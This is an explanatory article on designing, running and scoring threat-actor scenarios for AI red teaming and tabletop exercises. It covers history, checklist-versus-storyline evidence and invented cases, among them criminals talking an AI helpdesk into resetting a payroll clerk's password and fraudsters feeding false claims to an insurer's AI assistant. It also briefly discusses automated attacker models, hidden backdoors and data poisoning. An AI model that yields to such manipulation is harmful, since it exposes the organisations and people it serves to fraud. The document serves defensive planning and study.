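# Threat-actor scenarios in AI red teaming and tabletop exercises: how to build, run, score and publish them

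## What a threat-actor scenario is and how it is used

A threat-actor scenario is a storyline about an attack by a chosen attacker. The writer sets the attacker's goal, resources and limits, then follows the attack over time while people or AI systems play the attacker or the defenders. Governments, companies and AI developers use these scenarios to learn how far an attacker could get and how well the defenders would cope.

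An invented company has an AI helpdesk assistant that can reset staff passwords without a second proof of identity. A reviewer working down a list of controls would record the missing check as a medium-severity gap. A threat-actor scenario puts the same gap into a story. Two extortionists have no contact inside the company and a week to attack it. On Friday evening they persuade the assistant to reset a payroll clerk's password, and they change the bank details of forty employees. An alert goes to a mailbox that nobody opens until Monday, and salaries go out at six that morning. The scenario shows how the unread mailbox and the payment run add to the harm, and it prompts the question of who can stop payroll on a Sunday, which nothing on the list covers. The list has the advantage of breadth, since the reviewer also checked sixty other controls that play no part in this attack.

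The reviewer used a checklist method, working through a fixed list of threat types or controls with no attacker's story. The extortionists are the threat actor, the person, group, state or AI system whose attack an exercise is about. Careful writers base the threat actor on threat intelligence, which is evidence about real attackers, their aims and their methods. The red team is made up of the people or AI agents who think and act as the attacker, and the blue team is made up of the defenders.

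The choice of attacker determines what an exercise can find. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears cat burglars, but personnel files if it fears someone who would talk an employee into opening the vault, because lockpicks would only make that person look suspicious. If the bank equips its testers for the wrong criminal, it may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

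### Four formats

A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose measured results help to improve defences. This definition covers four quite different kinds of exercise.

| Format | Who plays | What comes out | What gets measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Officials, managers or technical staff; a facilitator supplies the attacker's moves | Decisions, notes and an after-action report | How well plans, roles and choices meet the exercise's objectives |
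| Live red-team test | Authorised attackers against a real organisation or product, and its defenders | A record of what the attackers tried and what happened | How far they got, and what stopped or detected them |
| Graded attack plan | A red team that writes, and experts who mark | A written plan that nobody carries out | The experts' scores, ideally for teams with and without AI |
| AI agent as attacker | An AI model, against another model or a computer network | A log of prompts or actions | The share of attacks that succeed, or the steps completed |

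A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which nobody touches a real system. Under FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's standard doctrine for exercises, a facilitator presents an event at a simulated time and gives the players a list of problems to work through as a group. The players are told that they are in a "no-fault environment". New information, called an inject, arrives at set moments. In the payroll story, an inject might be a call from the bank on Saturday. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. The report may carry a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which sets how far readers can share it. FEMA distinguishes the tabletop from the game, where teams make moves under rules and face the consequences, and from operations-based exercises, where people actually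 make phone calls or move equipment. The evidence from a tabletop is therefore about what people say they would do. The US government's 2024 exercise on AI security incidents and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises were tabletops.

In a live test, a team carries out the attack. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* describes this as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to attack or exploit an organisation's information systems. Under the official US definition, in the *red team* entry from NIST, the national standards agency, the team should demonstrate both the damage a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A break-in proves that a way in existed, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a different team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded.

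When an attack is too dangerous to stage, a red team can write the plan without carrying it out, as in RAND's study of biological attack planning. Experts then grade how workable the plan looks. To measure the effect of AI, the organisers also need a comparison group that plans without it. The difference between the groups is the uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with an AI system than without one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-team reports on AI models rarely include such a baseline, and that most exercises end as soon as a model produces harmful content, without testing what anyone could do with it. Grading plans goes further, but the grade is still an opinion about a document. A good plan also creates an information hazard, which is a risk that comes from spreading true information.

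The newest format automates the attacker's role. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an attack model writes the inputs, a target model responds and a judge model decides whether the attack worked. A more ambitious version puts an AI agent with hacking tools into a cyber range, an isolated copy of a computer network, and records how far it gets. This second kind of test can check the target's defences or show how dangerous the agent would be if attackers used it. The weak point of the simple version is the judge. Of the 18 tools CSET examined that can run tests directly against a model, more than half offer AI scoring, but their documentation contained nothing about how reliable the scores are.

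### From war games to AI models

The Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game, in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts. The phrase "red team" came much later. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces its formal use to the US military of the 1960s, when red meant the Soviet Union. The Pentagon was then running classified games about Vietnam in which senior officials played the enemy. The first, in February 1962, suggested that American intervention would fail. The United States intervened anyway, as even a sound exercise does not oblige anyone to act on its findings.

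RAND, the policy research institute that had run many of the Cold War simulations, gave the discussion exercise a form that others could repeat. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) put 239 people from the Washington defence world through one or more of four scenarios about the spread of nuclear weapons. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president. They began on "The Day Of", when a critical change upset the nuclear balance, and wrote the president a decision memo. They wrote a second memo on "The Day After", when somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and asked what policies would make the crisis less likely or less damaging. This last step is clever because it turns a crisis drill into a discussion of what to do now.

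The RAND team had considered having a second group of players act as the new nuclear power. It decided against this because each game might then develop differently, making the groups' answers hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the researchers from watching the participants. As a result, the opponent could not react to the players. Millot and colleagues chose the participants by hand, 39 of them from RAND itself. They said the findings had no statistical weight, but believed they had uncovered the main schools of thought.

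Two years later the method was applied to computer attacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995 with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. The scenario was a conflict around the year 2000 in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and the United States was attacked through its own networks. The exercise produced a list of seven features of this kind of warfare, including low cost of entry and the difficulty of telling an attack from an accident. It also led to a recommendation that the White House take charge of the problem. Participants almost always took the threat more seriously at the end than at the start. Molander and colleagues noticed the same change in themselves and attributed it to time spent on hard problems,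 but a few hours immersed in a gripping story could also have had that effect.

Government cyber exercises then grew very large. In 2008, Cyber Storm II involved 18 US federal agencies, nine states, five countries and more than 40 companies in a simulated attack on information technology, communications, chemical and transport systems.

Live testing developed alongside. By Majumdar and colleagues' account, the National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s, and after the attacks of September 2001 the CIA set up a "Red Cell" while the Army began teaching officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. The fullest statement of what the term had come to mean is the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers. It counts three activities as red teaming:

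- Playing the adversary. Since the early 1970s a Navy programme had hunted for ways in which the Soviet Union might find American missile submarines, and it worked from physics and operational realities more than from guesses about Soviet habits.
- Acting as devil's advocate. In 1998 a committee under Donald Rumsfeld read the same data on ballistic missiles as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions.
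- Giving independent judgment, as an advisory board does.

The Defense Science Board also judged that red teaming was not often done very well. Its task force members had served on red teams and had rarely received a clear statement of the team's purpose.

Few people in AI outside military and security circles had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

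### The dispute over "AI red teaming"

People disagreed about what "red teaming" meant before AI developers adopted the term, and its use in AI has made the problem worse. A 2017 NDU Press review of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* found "a small problem of definitions". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order mentioned adversarial methods, but a test could meet its definition without including an attacker with a goal.

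AI red teaming often means prompting a model until it produces something bad. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DEF CON and found that broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific threats. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to the topics that most easily produced bad output, so harder attacks may have gone untried. They concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety came close to "security theater".

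Since then, automated tools have taken over much of the prompting. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming as adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms. Of the 228 exercises and methods it reviewed, 190 were automated. That ratio describes published research, and companies may work differently in private. Still, most of the tools in CSET's survey feed preset prompts through a fixed sequence, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such automation blurs the line between red teaming and an ordinary safety benchmark. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that current practice reflects "narrow slices of AI risk", mostly those that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy.

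Critics want to return to an older, broader practice of red teaming, but they disagree about what it was. Majumdar and colleagues describe it as an exercise in critical thinking. They object to testing a product only after it is built. They would start when an organisation first has the idea, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and would involve managers, lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers. They also object to treating red teaming as a contest to break things, and describe a collaborative search for what could lead to failure in the real world.

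*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should focus on the attacker again. It compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming, using data from an earlier review. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement, scanning the target or exploiting the ordinary software around the model, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. The payroll extortionists, for example, used the assistant to get in and the unread mailbox to stay unnoticed.

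Both camps can trace their view to the Defense Science Board, whose definition of red teaming covered both the devil's advocate and the surrogate enemy. The claim that red teaming began as critical thinking is only partly right historically, because the wargame *Kriegsspiel* already included an enemy. A threat-actor scenario belongs mainly to the tradition that Sinha and colleagues defend.

The narrow practice can also be defended. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the main aim of AI red teaming is coverage, a view of everything harmful that a system might do, and thousands of varied prompts are a sensible way to pursue that. Some people also hold that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own testing methods and channels for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route either way. This reply is convincing for a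 product that can read mail or run code, but less so for a chatbot that gives an anxious user bad medical advice, because no attacker is involved.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal on hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, recommends that the US government pay for regular red-team exercises against the leading AI companies. The attackers would have to break into a company's systems and then tamper with its model development. Few existing teams can do both, because traditional red teams usually lack machine-learning expertise and machine-learning specialists may lack the tradecraft of a state intelligence service. The red team would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages in later rounds. *AI Integrity* expresses uncertainty about how to run such an exercise for one threat, the poisoning of the data from which a model first learns.

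## Choosing between a storyline and a checklist

A storyline takes longer to prepare than a checklist and covers less. It is worth the extra time when the danger lies in how weaknesses and people interact, because a reviewer with a checklist considers each entry separately. Results from several research groups' experiments mostly favour giving each person a specific point of view, but none of the experiments compared a full threat-actor scenario with a checklist.

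### What a storyline can expose

A storyline can show how weaknesses that do little harm alone become serious in combination. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes an imagined attacker called Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town and then failed to get a job there. Mike wants to leak sewage into parks and rivers and make it look like a malfunction. He steals a control computer and radio equipment from his old employer, silences the alarms at the pumping stations and orders them to release sewage. A checklist might have separate entries for missing equipment, who can send radio commands, and alarms. An auditor who found all three gaps could reasonably rate each one moderate, but together they let Mike pollute a river while the operators look for a mechanical fault. Mead based Mike on Vitek Boden, who was convicted over a sewage release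 in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000.

Handovers between teams are another common blind spot. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026), an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, makes the practitioners' case for exercises. West and Gologorsky report that exercises showed their own documented process for reporting and collaboration left out some colleagues and outside contacts. Exercises also raise practical questions, such as whether the recall roster (the list of people to call in) is up to date. They accept that checklists and response plans matter, but argue that leaders cannot tell from a plan how people will perform once an attacker does something unexpected.

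They offer experience but no figures, and part of their case is open to challenge, because an auditor could check a recall roster in an afternoon by calling the numbers. Someone who was left off the roster is much harder to find that way, and the gap is usually noticed when a participant in the exercise asks who will tell the supplier. SANS, which sells security training and so has an interest in the answer, describes similar confusion among executives, who become unsure during a crisis of their roles and of who owns a decision.

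During an incident, people also have to act before they know the facts. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, RAND asked players to advise the president on a massive cyberattack while the government was still trying to work out who was behind it. A checklist can record whether an organisation has a procedure for identifying attackers, but the people filling it in don't have to choose a response without knowing who attacked them.

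Every entry on a checklist may be good advice, but an organisation may not be able to afford them all, so choosing one can rule out another. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which a US team divided a limited stock of defence tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer problems, such as sensor manipulation. The team spread its tokens across both groups. The attacker, playing China, concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running. The designers set the rules for winning a target, so the length of the disruption is weak evidence about real ports. The game is useful because it made the players leave something thinly defended and deal with the consequences.

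The conflict can also be political. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a government that had publicly backed an AI developer whose model criminals were exploiting, so acting against the company meant the government had to admit its own failure.

Faster attacks strengthen the case for exercises. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany have warned about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further with AI. A timed exercise can test whether the people who must approve a shutdown can do so in twenty minutes when they normally take a day. Existing checklists are a poor guide to that, though they should still cover many of the weaknesses behind familiar attacks.

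### What a list does better

The great strength of a list is that it sends people to parts of a system that no storyteller would choose. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, is a good example. Its name stands for six types of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be another user or program
- tampering with data or other resources
- repudiation, where a user can deny having done something
- information disclosure
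- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining access that the system normally reserves for others

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, explains the procedure. The analyst first draws a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and databases. Each kind of element is open to some or all of six threat types. An outside customer, for instance, raises the risk of spoofing and repudiation, while a running program is open to all six. For each pairing of element and threat type, the analyst then works through a tree of more specific threats and discards those that the system's design rules out. Checking every pairing is tedious, but it gives the method its coverage.

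Checklists can also improve beginners' work. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Testing Checklist Intervention in CS2*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave programming students checklists for testing their code. These students' tests covered more of the code and caught more artificial faults than those of students without checklists. The study looked at ordinary software testing in a classroom, so it supports the general value of reminders more than any particular security checklist.

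The most obvious difference is cost. One reviewer can complete a checklist alone, whereas a tabletop exercise needs a writer, a facilitator and several hours from people whose time is expensive. The Center for Internet Security's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) notes that US state and local governments often lack the time, staff and money to create effective exercises, and recommends using generative AI to write scenarios faster. Participants must still set aside time for the exercise itself. Methods that simulate attacks on paper can also take a lot of time. Vernon, in *Evaluating Threat Modeling Methodologies*, judges one such method, PASTA, more realistic but complex and slow to use well, and advises teams to choose a method that suits their resources and expertise.

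A checklist is easier to repeat than a storyline, because a reviewer can ask the same questions next year and compare the answers, while players who have already seen a story know how it ends. West and Gologorsky argue that a series of comparable exercises can track progress too, though their example is a fictional analyst doing technical labs, which are easier to standardise than a crisis meeting. Checklist answers can still vary between reviewers. Two auditors will probably agree on whether a helpdesk requires a second proof of identity, but they may well disagree on whether somebody could tamper with a particular flow of data, because that takes judgment.

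STRIDE seems to suffer from this. In *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems*, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) rate it as demanding a lot of effort and giving inconsistent results, and the imagined-attacker method used for Mike as needing less effort and giving consistent ones. They base these ratings on published studies and case studies, and concede that they can only speculate about effectiveness without a comprehensive study of all the methods. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students using STRIDE and found that it was fairly easy to learn but relatively time-consuming, and that the students missed many threats. The study had no comparison group, so another method might have missed just as many.

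A good checklist score can also give false comfort. A War on the Rocks commentary on US military cyber forces warns that networks with perfect inspection scores will still fall to attackers if the defenders lack skill.

### The Software Engineering Institute study

The most direct comparison of lists with imagined attackers comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2015 and 2016, its researchers asked more than 250 people, from novices to working professionals, to find threats to an aircraft maintenance application and a drone. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another method and applied it to the other.

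The researchers tested three methods. Mike came from one of them, Persona non Grata, in which the team invents an unwelcome user with motives, goals and skills, then works out what that person would attack and how. The comparison Mead reports in most detail covers 53 sets of team results.

| Method | How a team looks for threats | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Breaks the system into parts and considers the six threat types for each | 13 | Great variation between teams |
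| Security Cards | Brainstorms with cards about attackers' motives, resources and methods and about the harm to people | 23 | Most threat types found, with substantial variation between teams |
| Persona non Grata | Imagines particular attackers and follows their aims to targets and methods | 17 | Narrowest focus, most consistent between teams |

The researchers examined how likely a team was to report a given threat that its method could find. The method based on imagined attackers did best on this measure, but no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. An organisation that runs one session with one team should therefore expect to miss more threats than it finds, whichever method it picks.

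A second comparison checked teams' results against the threat types that professionals had identified. With some methods, no team found certain types on the professionals' list. Some methods also led teams to many types that the professionals had not named. Mead leaves open whether these were mistakes or merely unusual ideas. Shevchenko and colleagues are harsher on Security Cards, which they say finds almost every type of threat but also produces many false positives.

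Consistent results can be incomplete. If ten teams all imagine a disgruntled employee, they will agree with one another but all overlook the same foreign intelligence service. Consistency is still useful to an organisation that can run only one session, because the result depends less on who takes part.

The study is a limited guide to storylines. It covered early software development, while STRIDE works best slightly later, once designers can draw the flow of data. It also used a lightweight version of STRIDE, and both choices may have weakened the method's results. Security Cards also prompt users to think about attackers, so the study does not cleanly separate thinking with an attacker in mind from thinking without one. The teams only listed threats, with nobody playing the defenders and no attack unfolding over time, so the study could not reveal the failed handovers and forced choices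 that are the main reason for running an exercise.

One way to broaden a narrow storyline is to imagine more attackers. In a follow-up study, 108 students in teams of three or four applied Persona non Grata to a drone system. A map of the threats to the lead drone in a group shows five attackers: a vengeful engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, a deceitful drone follower, a hacker who wants recognition and an angry activist. Some wanted to take control of the drone, others to ground the mission or ruin the company. The researchers then merged overlapping ideas into new attackers. The approach is appealing, but Mead acknowledges that the study covered one case and that nobody had measured the quality of the merged example.

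The Institute also designed a hybrid. Users, engineers and security experts brainstorm with Security Cards, keeping even ideas that seem unlikely. They then describe the attackers these ideas suggest, drop those with no realistic way in, spell out what the rest would do and finish with a formal risk assessment. Going from broad to narrow makes sense given what each method did well in the comparison. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, however, the study of the hybrid was inconclusive. They still recommend combining methods, because no single one covers a complex system.

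### Experiments on software inspection

Software engineers have tested a related question more rigorously and reported detection rates. Their experiments compare checklists with "scenarios", but they use that word for a procedure that reviewers follow to search a document for certain kinds of fault, with no attacker or plot. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about threat-actor scenarios.

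*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment with 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two software requirements documents. The one for a water-level monitoring system had 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26. Some reviewers had only a general classification of faults (the "ad hoc" method), while others also had a checklist. In the scenario teams, one member followed a procedure for finding inconsistent data types, another for finding incorrect functions and the third for finding missing or ambiguous functions.

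Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies. It reported that professional teams using scenarios found 38% of known faults, compared with 21% for the checklist and ad hoc teams combined. For student teams, the figures were 51% and 35%. Averaging the published team scores separately for each method gives a clearer picture.

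| Method | Faults found by student teams | Faults found by professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenario | 51% | 38% |

The checklist did not help the students, and the professionals did better without it. The professionals' figures come from only four inspections per method, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Teams that began with scenarios also had to keep using them in the second round, to stop the technique from influencing their use of the other methods. As a result, Porter and Votta could not rule out that those teams were more able.

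The students' results also suggest that a narrow focus need not blind people to other problems. Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did, yet students who followed the scenarios found more of the faults they were looking for and were no worse at spotting the others. If that held for security exercises, a team focused on one attacker's plan would still notice an unrelated gap. It may not hold, because a story, unlike a reading procedure, gives people a reason to ignore whatever lies outside the plot.

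An independent team could not reproduce the main result. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original investigators' materials and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. They describe difficulties in adapting the materials to people with a different culture and different skills. A ready-made exercise may likewise work less well for the people who buy it than for those who wrote it.

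A larger industrial study favoured scenarios. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, trained 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in three runs of 20. Each developer used both techniques, on different pieces of company code that an experienced programmer had seeded with typical defects. The checklist had 27 questions on one page. In perspective-based reading, the scenario-based alternative, one member of each pair read as a code analyst, working out what each function did and comparing it with the specification. The other read as a tester, making up test cases and tracing them through the code mentally.

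The pairs found on average between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the run and the technique. The reported effect sizes imply that perspective-based reading raised the detection rate by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points in the three runs. The second run's result was too weak to be convincing by itself, but the three together are strong evidence. The pairs' results also varied less with this technique. In the first run each developer spent about half an hour longer on it than on the checklist, but less time per defect in all three runs. Even so, 57% of the developers called the checklist the easiest technique to use, and only 18% chose perspective-based reading.

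Laitenberger and colleagues also reviewed earlier research on fault-based scenarios. Two student experiments had failed to confirm the advantage, possibly because the participants lacked relevant experience and had too much to learn at once. A statistical summary of five experiments still favoured scenarios, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

All this is better evidence for clear roles and instructions than for stories. Porter and Votta built their scenarios out of the checklist, replacing its questions with steps for answering them. Laitenberger and colleagues name four faults of ordinary checklists:

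- They reflect past defects, so reviewers overlook new kinds.
- They contain too many questions and too little advice on answering them.
- They do not make reviewers record their reasoning.
- They ask everyone to check everything.

An organisation could fix the last three faults without an imagined attacker, by dividing the list among its reviewers, telling each of them how to check their share and asking for notes. An imagined attacker might help with the first fault, because a person inventing ways to reach a goal is not confined to what has gone wrong before.

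The experiments also suggest that group discussion can lose findings. Among the Lucent professionals, meetings added 5.0% of the known faults on average, but the final record omitted 6.7% that individuals had already found. Fusaro and colleagues likewise found that meetings did not improve detection. Finding faults in a document is a different task from deciding what to do in a crisis, so these results are not a reason to avoid tabletops. They do suggest having participants write down the weaknesses they see before the discussion starts, which takes little effort.

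### A rule for choosing

The choice should depend on what the organisation needs to know. A checklist is the right tool for checking whether known protections are in place, especially across many similar systems or when the review must be repeated every year. It also suits a small organisation with nobody to spare for an exercise. A checklist works better if each reviewer has a defined share of the items and instructions for checking each one.

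A storyline alone makes sense when the basic checks are recent and the uncertainty is about people: who would notice, who would tell whom, and who would decide with incomplete information. It is also a sensible start for a system so new that there are few past failures to build a checklist from. In that case, it is better to sketch several different attackers before developing one, because the Software Engineering Institute's teams found only some types of threat with this approach.

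Most organisations with an important system should use a checklist first and then a storyline. This order is based on practical reasoning, as no experiment has settled which is best. The checklist finds simple gaps with little effort, so fifteen managers need not meet to discover that a password reset lacks an identity check. The organisation fixes what it can at once. The scenario writer then looks for two or three remaining gaps that an attacker could use together and builds the exercise around them. Afterwards, the organisation adds the lessons to the checklist. In the payroll case, it would add a sixty-second control, a check on who can stop a payment run on a Sunday.

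## Building the scenario: the attacker, the storyline and the timed events

A scenario writer first decides what the organisers need to learn from the exercise, then describes an attacker, outlines the attack and breaks the outline into timed events called injects. For each inject, the writer notes the question it should help answer and what the organisers expect to happen. Starting with the attack can produce a good story that tests nothing in particular.

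Larkfield Mutual is an invented insurer whose AI assistant reads claims, along with the photos and receipts that customers attach, and can approve payments of up to $500 without a human. The assistant approves about 3,000 small claims a week. Larkfield has worked through a checklist and fixed what it could, but three gaps remain. Nobody watches the total of small payments. After two weeks, the company deletes the assistant's record of why it approved a claim. No document names a person who may switch off automatic approval.

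### What the exercise must find out

Larkfield's question is narrow enough to discuss in an afternoon: if a group were collecting hundreds of small false payments, who would notice, how long would it take, and who would stop the payments? Any of the answers could be embarrassing, so the company might learn something from the exercise. Participants could not answer a question as broad as "Is our AI secure?" in that time.

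The writer of an AI scenario also has to decide what kind of incident it involves. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that a cyber incident could endanger an AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. Larkfield's case is a third kind, in which the assistant may be working as its makers intended while criminals feed it false information. The kind of incident affects who should take part, since an exercise about a model fault needs the supplier and one about fraud needs someone who deals with the bank.

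Settling the objectives early also avoids wasted work on an expensive exercise. In *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, Hays and White (2024) put the usual price of an exercise run by an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000. They report that CISA suggests at least three months of planning, starting with a meeting on the concept and objectives. The planners develop the scenario later, in stages separated by further meetings.

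Hays and White propose a smaller "micro-tabletop", in which one engineer or a small team works through a short scenario with a language model every week or so. The format suits a narrow question about one system, but it cannot show whether Larkfield's call centre would tell its fraud team about a strange complaint, because the two teams would not be in the same exercise.

### Describing the attacker

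Mead's template for Persona non Grata, the method that produced Mike the sewage contractor, has four headings:

- Motivation: why the person attacks, for instance for money, revenge, recognition or amusement.
- Goals: what the person wants to bring about, and how they plan to get away with it.
- Skills: what the person can do, plus other assets such as access to equipment or friends with the right expertise.
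- Misuse cases: the ways in which the person could abuse the system to reach those goals.

The attacker's plan to avoid being caught deserves careful thought because it determines what the defenders see and what they wrongly conclude. Mike, for example, wanted the pumping-station operators to mistake his leaks for malfunctions. Misuse cases also need to be written carefully. In the student study of a drone system, some entries combined several misuse cases, and others described no security threat. Listing one misuse case per line lets the writer later turn each line into an inject.

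The template needs a heading for the attacker's limits. Without limits, the writer can give the attacker new abilities whenever the defenders do well, to keep the plot on course, and the players soon realise that their decisions make no difference. If there is a written list of what the attacker cannot do, the facilitator has to follow the same rules as everyone else.

The writer also needs a sense of the attacker's scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces five levels of "operational capacity" from a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft.

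| Level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
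| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4 | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
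| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The levels describe operations, so the same hackers can appear at different levels in different operations. A capable group belongs in OC2 when it attacks at random and may belong in OC3 when it spends months on one company. OC3 also covers crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. A scenario writer has to choose between them, because the employee starts from inside the company.

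An attacker with a low capability level can still make a serious scenario. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who judged some attacks feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and tricking people (social engineering). These attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' human and process failures, which tabletop exercises are good at finding.

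AI complicates any scale that counts people and money. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave people no statistically significant uplift in offensive cyber tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made such capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. RAND's levels can accommodate this because each one covers operations "comparable to" those of a team of a given size. A novice whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals is therefore running an OC3 operation. The attacker description should list the people, the money and the work that AI does for them on separate lines.

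### Keeping the attacker realistic

AI companies now publish some of what they see criminals doing with their models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (working through a network after breaking in). Using its own scoring system, Anthropic rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six.

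The study's findings are a reason not to make an attacker more frightening by adding techniques. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used 30, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer account of the same research, reports that several low-risk actors used even more. The spies stood out because they had built a system in which the AI carried out most of the operation and people stepped in at a few key moments. A realistic description therefore records which decisions the attackers keep and which they leave to AI, because this determines the speed of the attack and so the time between injects.

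These figures cover only people Anthropic caught and knew enough about. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also describe the move towards later stages of an attack as subtle, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16 throughout the year. A scenario writer should not infer from this that every petty criminal can now move through a corporate network. The data stops in March 2026, so the writer should look for newer reports shortly before the exercise.

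The 832 accounts broke rules about cyberattacks, so they are an imperfect guide to insurance fraudsters. A better starting point for Larkfield is the Fight Fraud Framework from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It sets out fraudsters' tactics and techniques in a form that both fraud and cybersecurity teams can use.

Real incidents are good source material for a scenario, provided the writer disguises them. For *CyScenarioBench*, a test of AI models' hacking ability, Irregular extracts the attacker's decisions, the constraints and the surrounding conditions from a real incident. It arranges these into an attack tree, a branching diagram of the ways to reach a goal, and then builds a new environment around it. Irregular does this to stop models from succeeding by remembering a published case. Exercises with human players need the same disguise, because a security manager who recognises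 a famous breach will know what comes next.

Larkfield's attacker might look like this:

| Heading | The fraud group |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Money |
| Goals | Collect about $240,000 in eight weeks, in payments too small for a human to review, and leave before anyone investigates |
| Skills and assets | Six people with experience of insurance fraud, one of them good with AI tools; $8,000; other people's personal details |
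| Work left to AI | Preparing the paperwork; the people choose the target and handle the money |
| Capability level | About OC2 |
| Misuse cases | Claiming for losses that never happened; claiming in the names of real policyholders; sending more claims while the payments keep coming |
| Limits | No insider, no view of the assistant's settings, no threats to staff; the group leaves once payments slow down |

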